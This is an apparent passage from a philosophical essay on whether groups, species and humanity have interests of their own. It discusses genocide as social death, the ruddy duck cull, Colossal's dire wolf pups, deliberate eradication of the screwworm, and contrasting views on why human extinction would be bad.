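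Réaume limits such rights to claims against outsiders. The government might have to keep the school open, but the community could not force its teenagers to speak the language. If the speakers stopped caring about the language and were no worse off without it, nobody would have an interest left to protect.

### The interests of a corporate agent

Now suppose the speakers set up a language council with elected members, a budget and voting rules. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that some organised groups are agents over and above their individual members. To count as an agent, a group must be able to form beliefs and desires, act on them and keep them reasonably consistent. Churches, companies and states can do this, but a crowd cannot.

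The council's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose it has three members, and its rules require it to fund a school if a majority thinks the school is affordable and a majority thinks it would keep the language alive. One member accepts both claims, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Each claim has a majority, so the council funds the school, even though two members think it should not.

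A body like this could also have interests that conflict with the speakers' interests. The council exists to keep the language alive, so assimilation would defeat its purpose even if every speaker were better off. But this interest belongs to the council. The speakers had no corporate interest before they set it up and would have none if they dissolved it.

It is also unclear whether we owe a corporate agent anything for its own sake. In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener describe a successful lawyer who grew up in an orphanage that is now short of money. The lawyer seems to owe gratitude to the orphanage itself, since the staff who helped may all have left, and buying them flowers would not be enough. Yet we don't owe organisations everything we owe people. Goldman Sachs has no moral right to vote, and breaking up Standard Oil was nothing like killing someone.

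Lovett and Riedener conclude that individuals have an interest in taking part in successful group action, and that respecting this interest requires us to treat organisations *as if* they had a few claims on us, though they actually have none. List and Pettit think group agents should have rights, but only rights that benefit individuals. They also hold that something is good only if it is good for individual humans or other sentient beings. So a group can be an agent without its good ultimately mattering for its own sake.

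Miodrag Jovanović, who writes on the rights of nations and linguistic groups, disagrees. He holds that such groups can have value apart from what they contribute to their members' well-being. If he is right, the valley community might be worth preserving even if every speaker would be better off assimilating. But this value looks more like the final value of a painting than an interest.

### Genocide

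Genocide is the strongest example of a wrong done to a group. The United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948 covers groups based on nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. It lists five acts that count as genocide when the perpetrators aim to destroy one of these groups "as such", even if only partly: killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births, and forcibly transferring children to another group.

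Someone could destroy a group without killing anyone, by preventing births or transferring children. If a government sent every child in a valley with its own language to live with families in the capital, the language community would be gone within a lifetime. That would be a terrible wrong to the parents and children, but it also seems to involve a special kind of wrong that the same number of unconnected kidnappings would not.

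The words "as such" describe what the perpetrators intend, so they do not establish that the group is the victim. People can set out to destroy something that has no interests. An arsonist might want to destroy a library as such, and not merely the building or the books, even though the library has no interest in surviving.

In *Genocide and Social Death*, the philosopher Claudia Card (2003) argues that the special wrong of genocide is "social death", a harm to individuals. People's relationships with their contemporaries, and with earlier and later generations, give them an identity and make their lives meaningful. Genocide destroys these relationships, so survivors may be unable to pass on their language, their traditions or the projects they inherited. Card explicitly denies that genocide differs from other crimes by having groups as its victims. In her view, talk of targeting groups is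 only shorthand for a harm that individuals suffer because they belong to a group. *Social death and the loss of a 'world'* uses interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan to argue that her concept captures much of what victims and survivors lose.

Card defends her view against the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who argued that the Holocaust did not cut Jews off from Judaism because Judaism's central traditions endured. Card replies that the question is whether individual victims could stay connected to those traditions. Many had lost their families, their villages, and the synagogues and libraries that held their shared memories. Her reply seems right, and it suggests that we can learn little from a group's survival about how badly genocide has harmed its members. Someone who believes in group-level harm could answer that a group, like a person, can survive terrible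 injuries, but the injuries Card describes are all losses to individual people.

Sudden killings are harder for Card to explain. On the Eastern Front, mobile killing units murdered whole villages without warning, and people who die within minutes have little time to lose their social identity. Card thinks these villagers suffered a sudden social death before the physical one, but that description is strained. A better answer is her remark that some vital interests reach across generations and outlast a person's life. If people have an interest in passing on their traditions, killing everyone who could have inherited them defeats that interest, even if nobody is left to notice. This would help explain why wiping out a people is a different wrong from killing the same number of strangers scattered around the world.

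The wrong of genocide therefore probably reduces to wrongs that people suffer as members of a group, though it does not reduce to wrongs they could suffer as isolated individuals. Card adds that destroying a group is genocide only if the group contributes significantly to its members' social identity. If someone murdered everybody with a certain rare blood type, we would not usually think that the disappearance of the blood-type group was a further wrong. A believer in group interests might say that people who share a blood type are only an aggregate, but they differ from a people mostly in lacking the ties between members that Card's explanation already relies on.

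### Animal species

Species pass one test that philosophers set for groups with rights. French and Dwight Newman, who defends the rights of cultural groups as well as companies, both require such a group to remain the same while its members come and go. A species of hyena can do this for a million years. But passing this test is not enough, since a river also remains the same river while its water changes.

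If a species' interest is just the sum of its members' interests, the species has no interest of its own. The sum also gives no weight to rarity, so a hundred common mice count for more than ten rare ones. And a species could die out with little harm to its members, if the last few animals lived full lives but did not breed.

An interest that animals have as members of a group looks more promising, because many animals live in groups. The obvious objection is that animals do not value belonging to a species. A hyena may be attached to its pack, but it presumably has no idea of hyenas in general, so it cannot suffer from losing that identity as a genocide survivor can.

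Perhaps, though, members need not value a group to have a shared interest in it. In *Collectivities without Intention*, Cripps (2011) argues that individuals form a collectivity if they depend on one another to achieve a common goal or satisfy a fundamental interest, whether or not they know it. She applies this to a pack of hyenas that hunts a lion through subtle coordination. The pack achieves something no hyena achieves alone, and it can survive the loss of some members and the arrival of others. On this view, hyenas could have a shared interest in their pack without thinking about it.

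However, a pack is much smaller than a species. A hyena does not rely on packs a thousand miles away to eat. It does need a mate, which ties it to a breeding population, but a few healthy neighbours would meet that need. If a disease made every hyena sterile, the last generation could still have all the mates and hunting partners it wanted. The dependence that Cripps describes gives each hyena a stake in having other hyenas around during its own life, but not in whether hyenas exist a century later.

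The corporate account fails more simply, because no species has a procedure for forming judgements and acting on them. One could drop this requirement and say that a species, like an oak, has a good without making decisions, but Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, object that a species depends much less than an organism does on the coordinated working of its parts. They also warn against confusing the good of wolves with the good of the species *Canis lupus*. Wolves flourish partly by running in packs and avoiding injury, and a species does neither. If a species can do well, they think, it does so by having a large population, lasting a long time and adapting easily. On this view, wolves could be hungry and miserable while their species did well.

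### Humanity

"The interests of our species" can mean the good of other people or the good of *Homo sapiens* itself. Lawrence Johnson, who holds that species are living entities, means the latter, and uses it to explain why we should care about future generations. Our choices today affect who will be born. If a wasteful policy leads to a poorer future with different people in it, it is hard to identify anyone the policy has made worse off, because those people would not otherwise have existed. Johnson answers that the policy harms humanity, which already exists and will have those people as parts.

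Sandler and Crane argue that this would not help even if humanity had morally important interests. If humanity had an interest only in being numerous, long-lasting and adaptable, a huge and wretched population could satisfy that interest. Caring about a whole also does not require caring about each of its future parts. We can care about a woman, for example, without caring about every cell her body will contain in ten years. They add that Johnson's argument applies equally to every species, so each future bacterium would matter as much as each future person. Johnson could reply that humanity matters more than *E. coli*, but he would need a reason other than that both are living things.

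The sum account gives us strong reasons to protect humanity, since billions of people have an interest in staying alive. But those reasons concern people, and on this account the species has no interest beyond theirs.

Humanity also has no procedure for deciding as one body. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are states, and it cannot commit humanity to a decision the way a committee can commit a club. A world government might be a corporate agent, but its interests would belong to it and not to the species, much as the language council's interests belonged to the council. People could abolish such a government without making humanity worse off.

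The best reply is that people, as members of humanity, share an interest in its future. They can share this interest without thinking of themselves as members. Cripps points out that babies belong to families before they can share any of the family's aims, and that a teenager who disowns the family may still depend on it. Members also don't have to get along. In another of Cripps's examples, four men from rival gangs wash up on an island where each needs the others' help to survive. They would rather fight, but their dependence on one another still makes them a collectivity. Cripps suggests that the same idea might support a "collectivity of humanity", since people everywhere depend on one another to preserve the environment and avoid nuclear war, although she does not set out to defend this.

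Such dependence gives people now alive a shared interest in avoiding disaster, but mostly within their own lifetimes, like the hyenas' interest in having a pack. The interest extends further only if people have a stake in what happens after they die, and in this respect humans differ from hyenas. Card's account of genocide suggests that people have an interest in handing on what they inherited, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value now depends on there being people after us.

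If people do have this stake, humanity's future could meet Raz's conditions. It is a public good, because one person's stake in it takes nothing away from anyone else's. One person's interest could hardly oblige everyone else to bear the burden of protecting the climate for centuries, but the interests of billions might. These people would not need to have much else in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a city's pedestrians could have a collective right to safe walkways even if they share only an interest in walking safely.

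People's shared interest in humanity's future is a good reason to care about that future, but it does not give the species an interest of its own. The strength of the shared interest depends on how much people have at stake. Unusually, any duties it created would fall on the same people who share it, because humanity has no human outsiders. Réaume denies that a linguistic minority may force reluctant members to speak its language. For similar reasons, a shared interest in humanity's future would not by itself oblige anyone to have children.

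It is also uncertain exactly what people have an interest in. The valley's speakers want somebody to go on speaking their language, and children adopted from the capital could do that as well as the speakers' own. Humans may likewise share an interest in having heirs to carry on what they have begun, but that would not settle whether those heirs must be their biological descendants.

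## Hybrids, revived species and deliberate extinction

Someone who saves the last ten orchids in the flooded meadow saves several things at once. There are the living plants, the form they share (their typical look, genes and way of life), and the lineage that runs through them. An ordinary extinction destroys all of these together, so it can't show which of them people value. Some cases from conservation pull them apart:

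| Case | Living members | Characteristic form | Unbroken lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A species slowly evolves into another | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| A rare duck merges with a commoner one | Kept, as mixed birds | Lost by degrees | Kept, but no longer separate |
| A company edits grey wolves to resemble extinct dire wolves | Not restored | Restored slightly, if at all | Not restored |
| Scientists grow northern white rhinos from stem cells | Restored | Restored | Kept, through the cells |
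| People eradicate a fly in the wild but keep a laboratory colony | A few kept | Kept | Kept |
| People eradicate a fly everywhere | Lost | Lost | Lost |

### The ruddy duck cull

The ruddy duck is a small American duck that now lives wild in Europe. In *Genetic studies facilitated management decisions on the invasion of the ruddy duck*, Muñoz-Fuentes, Green and Negro trace the European birds to four males and three females that a British wildfowl centre imported in 1948. About 90 of their descendants escaped between 1953 and 1973, and by 2000 Britain had nearly 6,000 ruddy ducks. Some reached Spain, where the endangered white-headed duck had recovered from 22 birds in the 1970s to around 2,000. Observers there recorded the first hybrids of the two species in 1991. Because these hybrids can be fertile, conservationists feared a "hybrid swarm", a population so mixed that no pure white-headed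 ducks remain.

The British government decided to shoot the country's ruddy ducks. According to Henderson's *UK Ruddy Duck Eradication Programme* (2013), marksmen and researchers killed 134 in early tests from 1993 to 1995, 5,065 in regional trials from 1999 to 2005, and over 7,300 between 2005 and July 2013. The total, about 12,500, is several times the number of white-headed ducks in Spain. Spanish teams had shot 84 ruddy ducks and 57 hybrids by the end of 2000, according to the Global Invasive Species Database.

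The cull largely worked. Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues found no ruddy duck genes in 63 white-headed ducks from Spain and reported no sightings of hybrids there after 2008. The Council of Europe's *Expert Meeting on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025) put the number of ruddy ducks left in Britain at about 11. But ruddy ducks were still breeding in France and the Netherlands, so Europe missed its target of removing them from the wild by 2025. The Council of Europe (2025) reports that governments extended the eradication plan by a year and asked experts to draft a new one during 2026.

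It is hard to name any individual duck that gained enough to justify the cull. The birds that were shot gained nothing, and a white-headed duck that mates with a ruddy duck can still raise healthy chicks. The cull may have spared some white-headed ducks from competition, since the two species want similar food and habitat, but that was not the main reason for it. The GB Non-native Species Secretariat's *Ruddy Duck Project* describes hybridisation as the greatest threat to the white-headed duck's survival "as a separate species". *Ruddy Ducks*, by the British animal rights group Animal Aid, complains that the label "impure hybrids" doomed the birds.

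If nobody had intervened and the two species had merged completely, many of the ducks on Spanish lagoons would still descend from white-headed ducks in an unbroken line. The merger would have ended the lineage's separateness, and with it the white-headed form. Someone who cares only about unbroken descent therefore has no reason to support the cull. Its defenders have to value either the form or the separateness.

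Some British critics argued that the ducks were a single species because they could interbreed. Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues answer that ducks of very different kinds often produce fertile hybrids. These two lineages had been separate for several million years, and neither is the other's closest relative. They are clearly two species on a lineage definition, though the critics had a point on a strict interbreeding definition. It would be odd if the lives of 12,500 birds depended on which definition we chose.

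### Whether genetic integrity matters

The cull protected what conservation biologists often call "genetic integrity". The philosopher Yasha Rohwer and the environmental writer Emma Marris argued in 2015 that nobody has a basic duty to preserve it. Tanyi reports in *On the Intrinsic Value of Genetic Integrity* (2015) that they define it as the property that disappears when genes from another population mix in. One of their examples is the American bison, some of which carry cattle genes.

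They are arguing against a *prima facie* duty, which is a duty that always counts for something, even when other reasons outweigh it. Christian (2015), in *Nature's Legacy*, sets out the possible grounds for such a duty and why Rohwer and Marris reject each one:

- Genetic purity might be good in itself. But genomes change in every generation, and species sometimes interbreed without any human help. Rohwer and Marris don't think these changes are bad.
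- Freedom from human-caused change might be good in itself. But people sometimes cross two populations to save one of them from extinction, which seems fine. And since human activity now affects the whole planet, *all* current genetic change would be bad, which seems absurd.
- Integrity might be useful, because it protects the variety of species or the health of offspring. But these don't always require integrity, so any duty here is really a duty to protect variety or health.

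Rohwer and Marris also use a test from the philosopher G. E. Moore, which is to imagine a thing existing entirely alone and ask whether it would still be good. They compare a world that contains only pure bison with one that contains only bison with a few cattle genes. They think that anyone who finds value in the first must also find it in the second, so purity can't be the source of the value.

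Tanyi is tempted to say that only the world of pure bison has value. This is hard to accept, since a herd with a trace of cattle ancestry would graze, breed and look much like any other. The weaker claim that the pure world is slightly better is easier to believe, and it is enough to support a *prima facie* duty. Tanyi makes a similar point about natural genetic change, which could be bad in one respect but fine overall. This is consistent, but it implies that every generation of every species brings a small loss, and it is not clear who or what bears that loss.

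Tanyi's more interesting suggestion is that a species might keep its identity through continuity, as a person does on some accounts. A woman of eighty can be the same person as a girl of eight because a chain of connected stages joins them, although she has changed in almost every way. Likewise, a species could keep its identity while its gene pool changed indefinitely, so long as each stage depended on the one before. This avoids the objection about natural change, but it also seems to make hybridisation harmless, because the gene pool of a hybrid swarm depends on the white-headed ducks that went into it. To rule the swarm out, we would have to add that each stage must belong to the same species, which is the point in dispute.

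Christian defends integrity in a narrower sense, as freedom from human changes that divert a genome from its natural course. He thinks a species is something we have inherited from nature, and that protecting its genome is like protecting a wilderness. He accepts the conclusion, which Rohwer and Marris find absurd, that all such changes are somewhat bad, though often only slightly.

Christian's view explains why people in the duck dispute argued about how the ruddy ducks had arrived. Opponents of the cull said the ducks might have crossed the Atlantic by themselves, and researchers used DNA to show that they had not. This question is decisive on Christian's view, but it would be irrelevant if only the separateness of the white-headed duck mattered. However, if a storm had blown seven ruddy ducks to Spain, the white-headed duck could have vanished just as completely, and Christian could not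 have objected on the ground of integrity. Many people who supported the cull would presumably still have wanted to save the white-headed duck.

Christian also objects, more simply, that we can have a duty to preserve something even if it isn't good in itself. Genetic integrity might be useful so often, and its effects so hard to predict, that we should always count its loss as a drawback. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but it supports caution rather than the idea that a pure lineage has final value.

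Rohwer and Marris's argument mostly holds up against these replies, and it is compatible with the cull. They allow that we may have to protect genetic integrity to preserve the variety of species, and a hybrid swarm would have meant the loss of a species. But their argument undermines the idea that any foreign ancestry is a defect. If a white-headed duck had one ruddy duck among its distant ancestors, that alone would be a poor reason to shoot it.

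### Dire wolves

On 7 April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out in the Americas about 12,000 years ago. Its scientists had read dire wolf DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, according to Scientific American. They then edited cells from a living grey wolf and cloned them to produce three pups.

The scientists made 20 edits. The company estimates that the two species share 99.5% of their DNA. A wolf's genome has roughly 2.4 billion letters, so the other 0.5% comes to about 12 million differences.

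Eleven days after the announcement, *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) concluded that the pups are neither dire wolves nor "proxies", or stand-ins that could benefit conservation. The paper came from the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which advises the International Union for Conservation of Nature on wild members of the dog family. The group found no evidence that the pups resemble dire wolves or differ in form from grey wolves. It added that the dire wolf's ecosystem, including prey such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, no longer exists.

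Colossal partly conceded the point. Boing Boing's *Colossal exaggeration scientist admits dire wolves are just big gray wolves* (2025) quotes its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, as saying that the animals are "grey wolves with 20 edits" and that people call them dire wolves colloquially. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reports that she defends the name by classifying species by appearance. This is close to Darwin's test of form, which the pups would pass only if they looked like dire wolves. Colossal's *IUCN SSC Alignment* calls the work a "dire wolf proxy project" for developing conservation tools, a description the specialists also dispute. The argument continued into January 2026, when the Genetic Literacy Project's *'The dire wolf isn't back'* asked whether the project was a failure or the cutting edge of conservation.

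Colossal's research is also relevant to the ducks. In an early version of a paper described by National Geographic, the company's team proposes that the dire wolf lineage began about 4.5 million years ago, when two kinds of canid interbred. If so, a policy of keeping lineages separate would have prevented the dire wolf from existing. Interbreeding can destroy a distinctive form, but it can also produce one over a long enough time.

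### Whether a perfect copy would be enough

The pups are a poor test of whether form is what matters, because they have so little of a dire wolf's form. Suppose instead that Colossal had made all 12 million changes and produced an animal with a dire wolf's exact genome. Its ancestors would still be grey wolves. Would it lack anything that matters?

Robert Elliot, in *Faking Nature*, gives a reason to think so, though he is writing about landscapes. He considers a company that wants to mine some sand dunes and promises to rebuild them afterwards exactly as they were. The promise is meant to show that nothing of value will be lost. Elliot disagrees:

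1. A perfect forgery of a painting is worth less than the original, even if nobody can tell them apart, because it has a different origin.
2. Part of the value of wild nature also depends on its origin, since natural processes produced it and people did not.
3. The rebuilt dunes would have a different origin from the old ones.
4. So they would lack part of the old value, however skilled the work.

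Elliot argues that the company cannot treat the rebuilt dunes as fully making up for the loss of the originals. He can still accept that the rebuilt dunes have value. They are better than a pit, just as a good copy of a lost painting is well worth having.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with forgery. He argues that Elliot's case requires distinguishing malicious restoration, which people use to excuse destroying something, from restoration without this purpose. A museum that repairs a torn painting is not forging anything, and someone who replants a meadow with seed from its surviving orchids similarly seems to be repairing it. But repair needs something left to work on, and no living part of the dire wolf remains, so the perfect copy would be closer to a repainted picture than to a mended one.

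Deceit may be part of what people dislike about forgeries. Much of the anger at Colossal was about the name, and an honest label would remove that anger. But most people still value an honestly labelled replica of a painting less than the original, so deceit can't be the whole explanation. A better one is that a painting is an achievement, and copying it does not repeat the achievement. Rolston regards species as achievements too, but nobody set out to create them, and it is unclear how much of our admiration for artists should carry over to species.

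Elliot's argument also combines freedom from human manufacture with the right line of descent, though a living creature can have one without the other. The northern white rhino is a useful contrast with the dire wolf. Callender (2021), in *On the Horns of a Dilemma*, explains that only two females are left and that the best hope for this subspecies is to produce new animals from stem cells. The calves would owe their existence to laboratory work, but if the cells came from northern white rhinos, the calves would be their biological descendants. They should therefore count as partly fake to someone who objects to human manufacture but as real to someone who values the lineage.

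Most people would probably accept the calves as northern white rhinos more readily than an edited grey wolf as a dire wolf, which suggests that descent matters to them. But the comparison is unfair unless the wolf's genome is as accurate as the rhino's, and if we imagine that it is, the difference feels smaller. Such a wolf would also have a causal link of some kind to real dire wolves, since it would have its genes only because they had theirs, but the link would run through a tooth and a computer file instead of through parents. Anyone who insists that the link must run through parents needs to explain why.

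A person who values only the form has no such difficulty, but faces an uncomfortable implication. If we could store the genome of every threatened species and rebuild the species later, letting one die out would be no worse than storing it for a while. Science Media Centre quotes the zoologist Philip Seddon, who chaired the group that wrote the conservation union's rules on proxies: "for now extinction really is forever". The possibility that this will change matters much more if we value only the form than if we also value the lineage.

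### Eradicating a species on purpose

The screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae burrow into the flesh and eat it, and the infections that follow can kill the animal. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (*Science*, 2025), Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues ask whether people may wipe out a species like this. Rohwer is one of the paper's 19 authors, who include ethicists, ecologists and geneticists.

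Several countries have already removed the screwworm from their territory. Factories rear huge numbers of flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them from planes. Wild females mate with the sterile males and leave no offspring. This cleared North America and, until a recent resurgence, Central America, but it probably costs too much to use across most of South America. Geneticists have therefore made a strain whose female larvae need the antibiotic tetracycline to mature. A factory can withhold the drug and release only males, which is cheaper and more effective. If it released those males unsterilised, they would pass the female-killing gene to their offspring. A gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, could spread the gene through many generations.

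Most of the authors find the case for eradicating the screwworm compelling. The fly causes painful deaths in livestock, wild animals and sometimes people, and the resurgence suggests that local eradication may not last. Kaebnick and colleagues weigh this against the fly's intrinsic value and its role in nature, such as keeping deer numbers down. But removing it from North and Central America has had no known major environmental effect.

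They reach a different conclusion about the mosquitoes that carry malaria, even though malaria kills over half a million people a year. If extinction were necessary, the case for it would arguably be stronger here than for the screwworm. But the disease comes from a parasite, *Plasmodium*, which people can attack with bed nets, vaccines, better health care and perhaps mosquitoes modified so they cannot carry it. People in parts of Africa may need to suppress mosquitoes for a time, which poses a very slight risk of wiping them out completely. Eliminating *Plasmodium* would itself be a deliberate extinction, but the authors think it would be easier to justify.

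House mice, black rats and Norway rats threaten native birds with extinction on many islands. A gene drive that skews the rodents' sex ratio could remove them more humanely than poison, but a modified rat might escape and spread the drive to the mainland. Kaebnick and colleagues hold that even local eradication is wrong if it carries more than a negligible risk of global extinction. Researchers are therefore trying to design drives that fade after a while or affect only one population.

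None of this authorised eradication. When the paper appeared in May 2025, nobody had sought approval to use the new screwworm methods to eradicate the fly, and the gene drive still needed research. The international plan for South America relied on the older method of releasing sterile flies. The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species* adds that the argument does little to justify an aggressive "God Squad", the nickname of a United States committee that can exempt projects from the law protecting endangered species. Eradicating a flesh-eating fly is different from letting a fish die out because it is in the way of a dam.

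### How much a species' value weighs

Kaebnick and colleagues conclude that the value of species is high but not absolute. If their view of the screwworm is correct, they are clearly right that it is not absolute, because no amount of suffering could justify ending a species whose value overrode everything else.

The evidence that species have high value in themselves is weaker than it looks. The mosquito case does not test this, because extinction is unnecessary there. People's refusal to risk losing rats, which they despise, seems to be better evidence, but there are good reasons for caution even if the species has no value in itself. Rats and mice also live in places where other species may depend on them, and a gene drive that escaped would be hard to stop. People also do not seem to add up the value of species. If every species counted equally, losing one kind of rat to save a dozen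 kinds of bird would be clearly worthwhile. Perhaps people think that causing an extinction is worse than allowing several, or perhaps they expect to save the birds by safer means.

The screwworm case is also less drastic than the word "extinction" suggests, because Kaebnick and colleagues use "full extinction" to mean eradication everywhere outside holding facilities. If a laboratory kept a colony, the fly's form and lineage would survive, and someone who gives species great final value could approve of the plan with fairly little regret. Rolston could not, because he dislikes zoos. Destroying the last colony would be a harder choice and would do much less good, since captive flies don't harm cattle.

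Ronald Sandler, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, takes a more sceptical view of species in his book *The Ethics of Species* (2012). As he had earlier with Crane, he denies that a species has a good of its own. He also denies that it has final value independently of what anyone cares about. A species can be useful, and people can value it for its own sake, but the second kind of value depends on their attitudes. On this view, the boundary between two species has no moral importance in itself. Sandler's reasons for protecting white-headed ducks are that people treasure them and that losing them could do harm, not that mixing genes is wrong in itself.

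On accounts like Rolston's and Christian's, the value of a species does not depend on human attitudes. Kaebnick and colleagues note that Western conservationists often go further and hold that all species have equal intrinsic value. But conservationists have rid endangered animals of parasites that live on no other host, such as the condor louse. If the louse had the same value as the condor, its loss should have caused some anguish. Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that a dislike of parasites, or an old habit of ranking creatures from lower to higher, may be influencing these decisions.

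Sandler can easily explain the practice, because people love condors and hardly anyone loves lice. But this doesn't justify the practice, and people may be treating lice unfairly. His view also seems to make the value of the drab orchid in the meadow depend on whether anyone cares about it. He can reply that many people care about wild species in general, including ones they will never see, but this works only while such people exist. A defender of strong final value will say that the orchid would be worth saving even if everyone stopped caring, and Sandler will say that nobody would then have a reason to save it.

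Both sides can accept the eradication of the screwworm, so we can't use that case to choose between them. A better test would be a fly that does almost no harm. Suppose it slightly irritates cattle, nothing depends on it, nobody is fond of it, and a safe gene drive could eradicate it cheaply. If a species has strong final value, we should leave the fly alone. On Sandler's view, we may eradicate it unless somebody minds. Many people would hesitate, which is some evidence that they value species as such. Their hesitation may also be ordinary caution about doing something irreversible to a system they don't fully understand, and that caution is very hard to set aside even in a hypothetical case.

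## Why human extinction would be bad, and whether the reasons concern the species

People usually picture human extinction as a catastrophe, terrible mostly because billions of people die. Those deaths make it hard to see whether anything else about extinction is bad. So suppose that everybody now alive freely decides to have no more children. They live long, comfortable lives, simple machines look after the last of them in old age, and after about 120 years nobody is left. Nobody has died early or missed out on a child they wanted.

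Many people feel that human extinction would be a great loss, but they give very different reasons. These might concern the species itself, or only people and what they make and do. Some reasons might no longer apply if suitable successors, biological or artificial, took over as the last humans died.

### Three families of views

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Torres then sorts opinions into three groups:

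- On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for example because people suffer or die early.
- On further-loss views, the state of being extinct is bad as well, because of what it rules out.
- On pro-extinctionist views, that state would be better than humanity's continued existence.

People in all three groups can agree about most disasters. Most pro-extinctionists condemn mass murder, and David Benatar, a leading pro-extinctionist, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children. The groups disagree about what happens when the last person dies. Suppose a plague kills more people every day, and we plot how bad things have become. On an equivalence view, the line climbs until the last death and then stays level. On a further-loss view, it jumps at that point, and on a pro-extinctionist view, it falls. Derek Parfit thought the jump was so large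 that the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

Equivalence theorists find nothing bad in the case of the childless last generation, because the process of going extinct harms nobody. Torres broadly agrees. Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view in the nineteenth century. He saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

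### The happy lives that nobody would live

Utilitarians like Sidgwick care about the happiness that future people would have had. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts another ten million years, the population stays constant and people live for 100 years on average. If their lives would be good, the last generation's choice prevents an enormous amount of happiness.

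This reason concerns the interests of individuals, not of the species, which matters only because it produces them. On this reasoning, successors with equally good lives would be just as good, and a larger number of them would be better. The largest estimates of what we could lose include such successors. Torres cites a figure of at least 10^58 future people, which assumes digital people living in vast computer simulations.

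But many philosophers doubt that we have any reason to create happy people for their own sake. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong, roughly, if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can count only the pain, the deaths and the trauma. People who are never created bear no burden, so no one is in a position to object to their not being created. The end of rational life is an impersonal loss, and Scanlon does not let people reject a principle on impersonal grounds. If she is right, the last generation does nothing wrong by letting humanity end, unless this harms people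 in the ways that count.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, question why only burdens should count as grounds for rejecting a principle. They borrow an idea from Parfit's last work, that existence can be good for a person without being *better* for them than never existing. If we don't create someone who would have had a good life, we have not burdened them, but we have failed to benefit them. They argue that this failure could also be grounds for rejecting a principle.

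They are right that nothing in contractualism obviously forbids counting benefits, but their proposal seems to give a complaint to every happy child a couple could have had but didn't. They can reply that such complaints are weaker than those of existing people, but most of us don't think that a couple who stop at two children face even a weak complaint. Finneron-Burns's argument is also limited, because it only addresses whether extinction would be *wrong*. Burning a great painting in a sealed vault might wrong nobody and still be a loss, and the same could be true of ending humanity.

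### What people now have at stake

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler considers how the prospect of human extinction would affect people who are already alive. He discusses the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. The infertility doesn't cause anyone to die early, but Scheffler expects that many of us would despair and lose interest in much of what gives our lives value. For example, someone working on a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop might see little point in continuing, because few patients would be left to treat.

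Scheffler also thinks valuing is partly conservative, because to value singing, friendship or family celebrations is partly to want them to continue. All of these would end with us, so the childless last generation may have a much worse time than the story suggests. Torres accepts that knowing the end was coming could cause extra suffering, but counts that suffering as part of the process of dying out, so an equivalence theorist can take it seriously too.

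It is hard to know how much people would despair. Enjoying a meal with friends, a swim or a good novel doesn't seem to depend on anyone being alive in 200 years, and people who had freely chosen to be the last generation might face extinction calmly. Scheffler's claim is most convincing for work that takes several lifetimes.

James Lenman accepts this kind of concern but draws a much more modest conclusion from it. In *On becoming extinct* (2002), he argues that it doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view when humanity disappears, but that a local and personal wish for successors who will think about us and our work is reasonable. He regards this wish as a decent part of an ethical life, like the ordinary desire for children, but one that should give way if the successors would suffer badly.

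One might object that the same reasoning would make it unimportant when any of us dies, since we all die eventually. But someone who dies at twenty misses a life they had an interest in living. The comparison works only if humanity has such an interest too, and neither selection nor the theories of group interests gave much reason to think it does. Without that interest, Lenman's claim is harder to refute than it first appears, and refuting it requires some value that grows as humanity lasts longer.

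For Scheffler and Lenman, the interests at stake belong to living people. Whether successors would satisfy those interests depends on what each person cares about. A mathematician might be happy for machines to use her theorems, but the cancer researcher needs patients with bodies like ours. A woman who longs for grandchildren would probably not accept a machine in their place.

### Unfinished work and debts to the past

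Extinction may also be bad because it would leave important business unfinished, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Torres gives the example of a complete scientific theory of the universe, and quotes a 1971 article that lists world peace, universal prosperity and the rule of law. Bennett regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference that others did not have to share.

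Unfinished projects give us a reason to carry on until they are done, which may not be forever. Non-human successors could finish some of these projects for us. If machines completed the theory of the universe, the work would be complete, just as strangers can finish a cathedral that others began. But some projects are about humanity itself, so only humans can finish them. If people never stopped fighting and peaceful machines then replaced them, humanity would not have made peace.

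Kaczmarek and Beard think we also have obligations to the dead. In a 2020 article, described in Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), they argue that earlier people made grave sacrifices for future generations and for the long-term future of the species. Those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living, so we would wrong the people who made them if we let humanity end.

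Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that "realising the benefits" of a sacrifice is ambiguous. If someone died to free a country in 1944, several generations have already benefited, and it would be strange to call the death pointless because only three more generations will follow, not three hundred. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that bringing people into existence benefits them, which is the same point on which she disagrees with Beard and Kaczmarek about contractualism. The argument also seems to let people impose duties on later generations by making sacrifices that nobody asked for.

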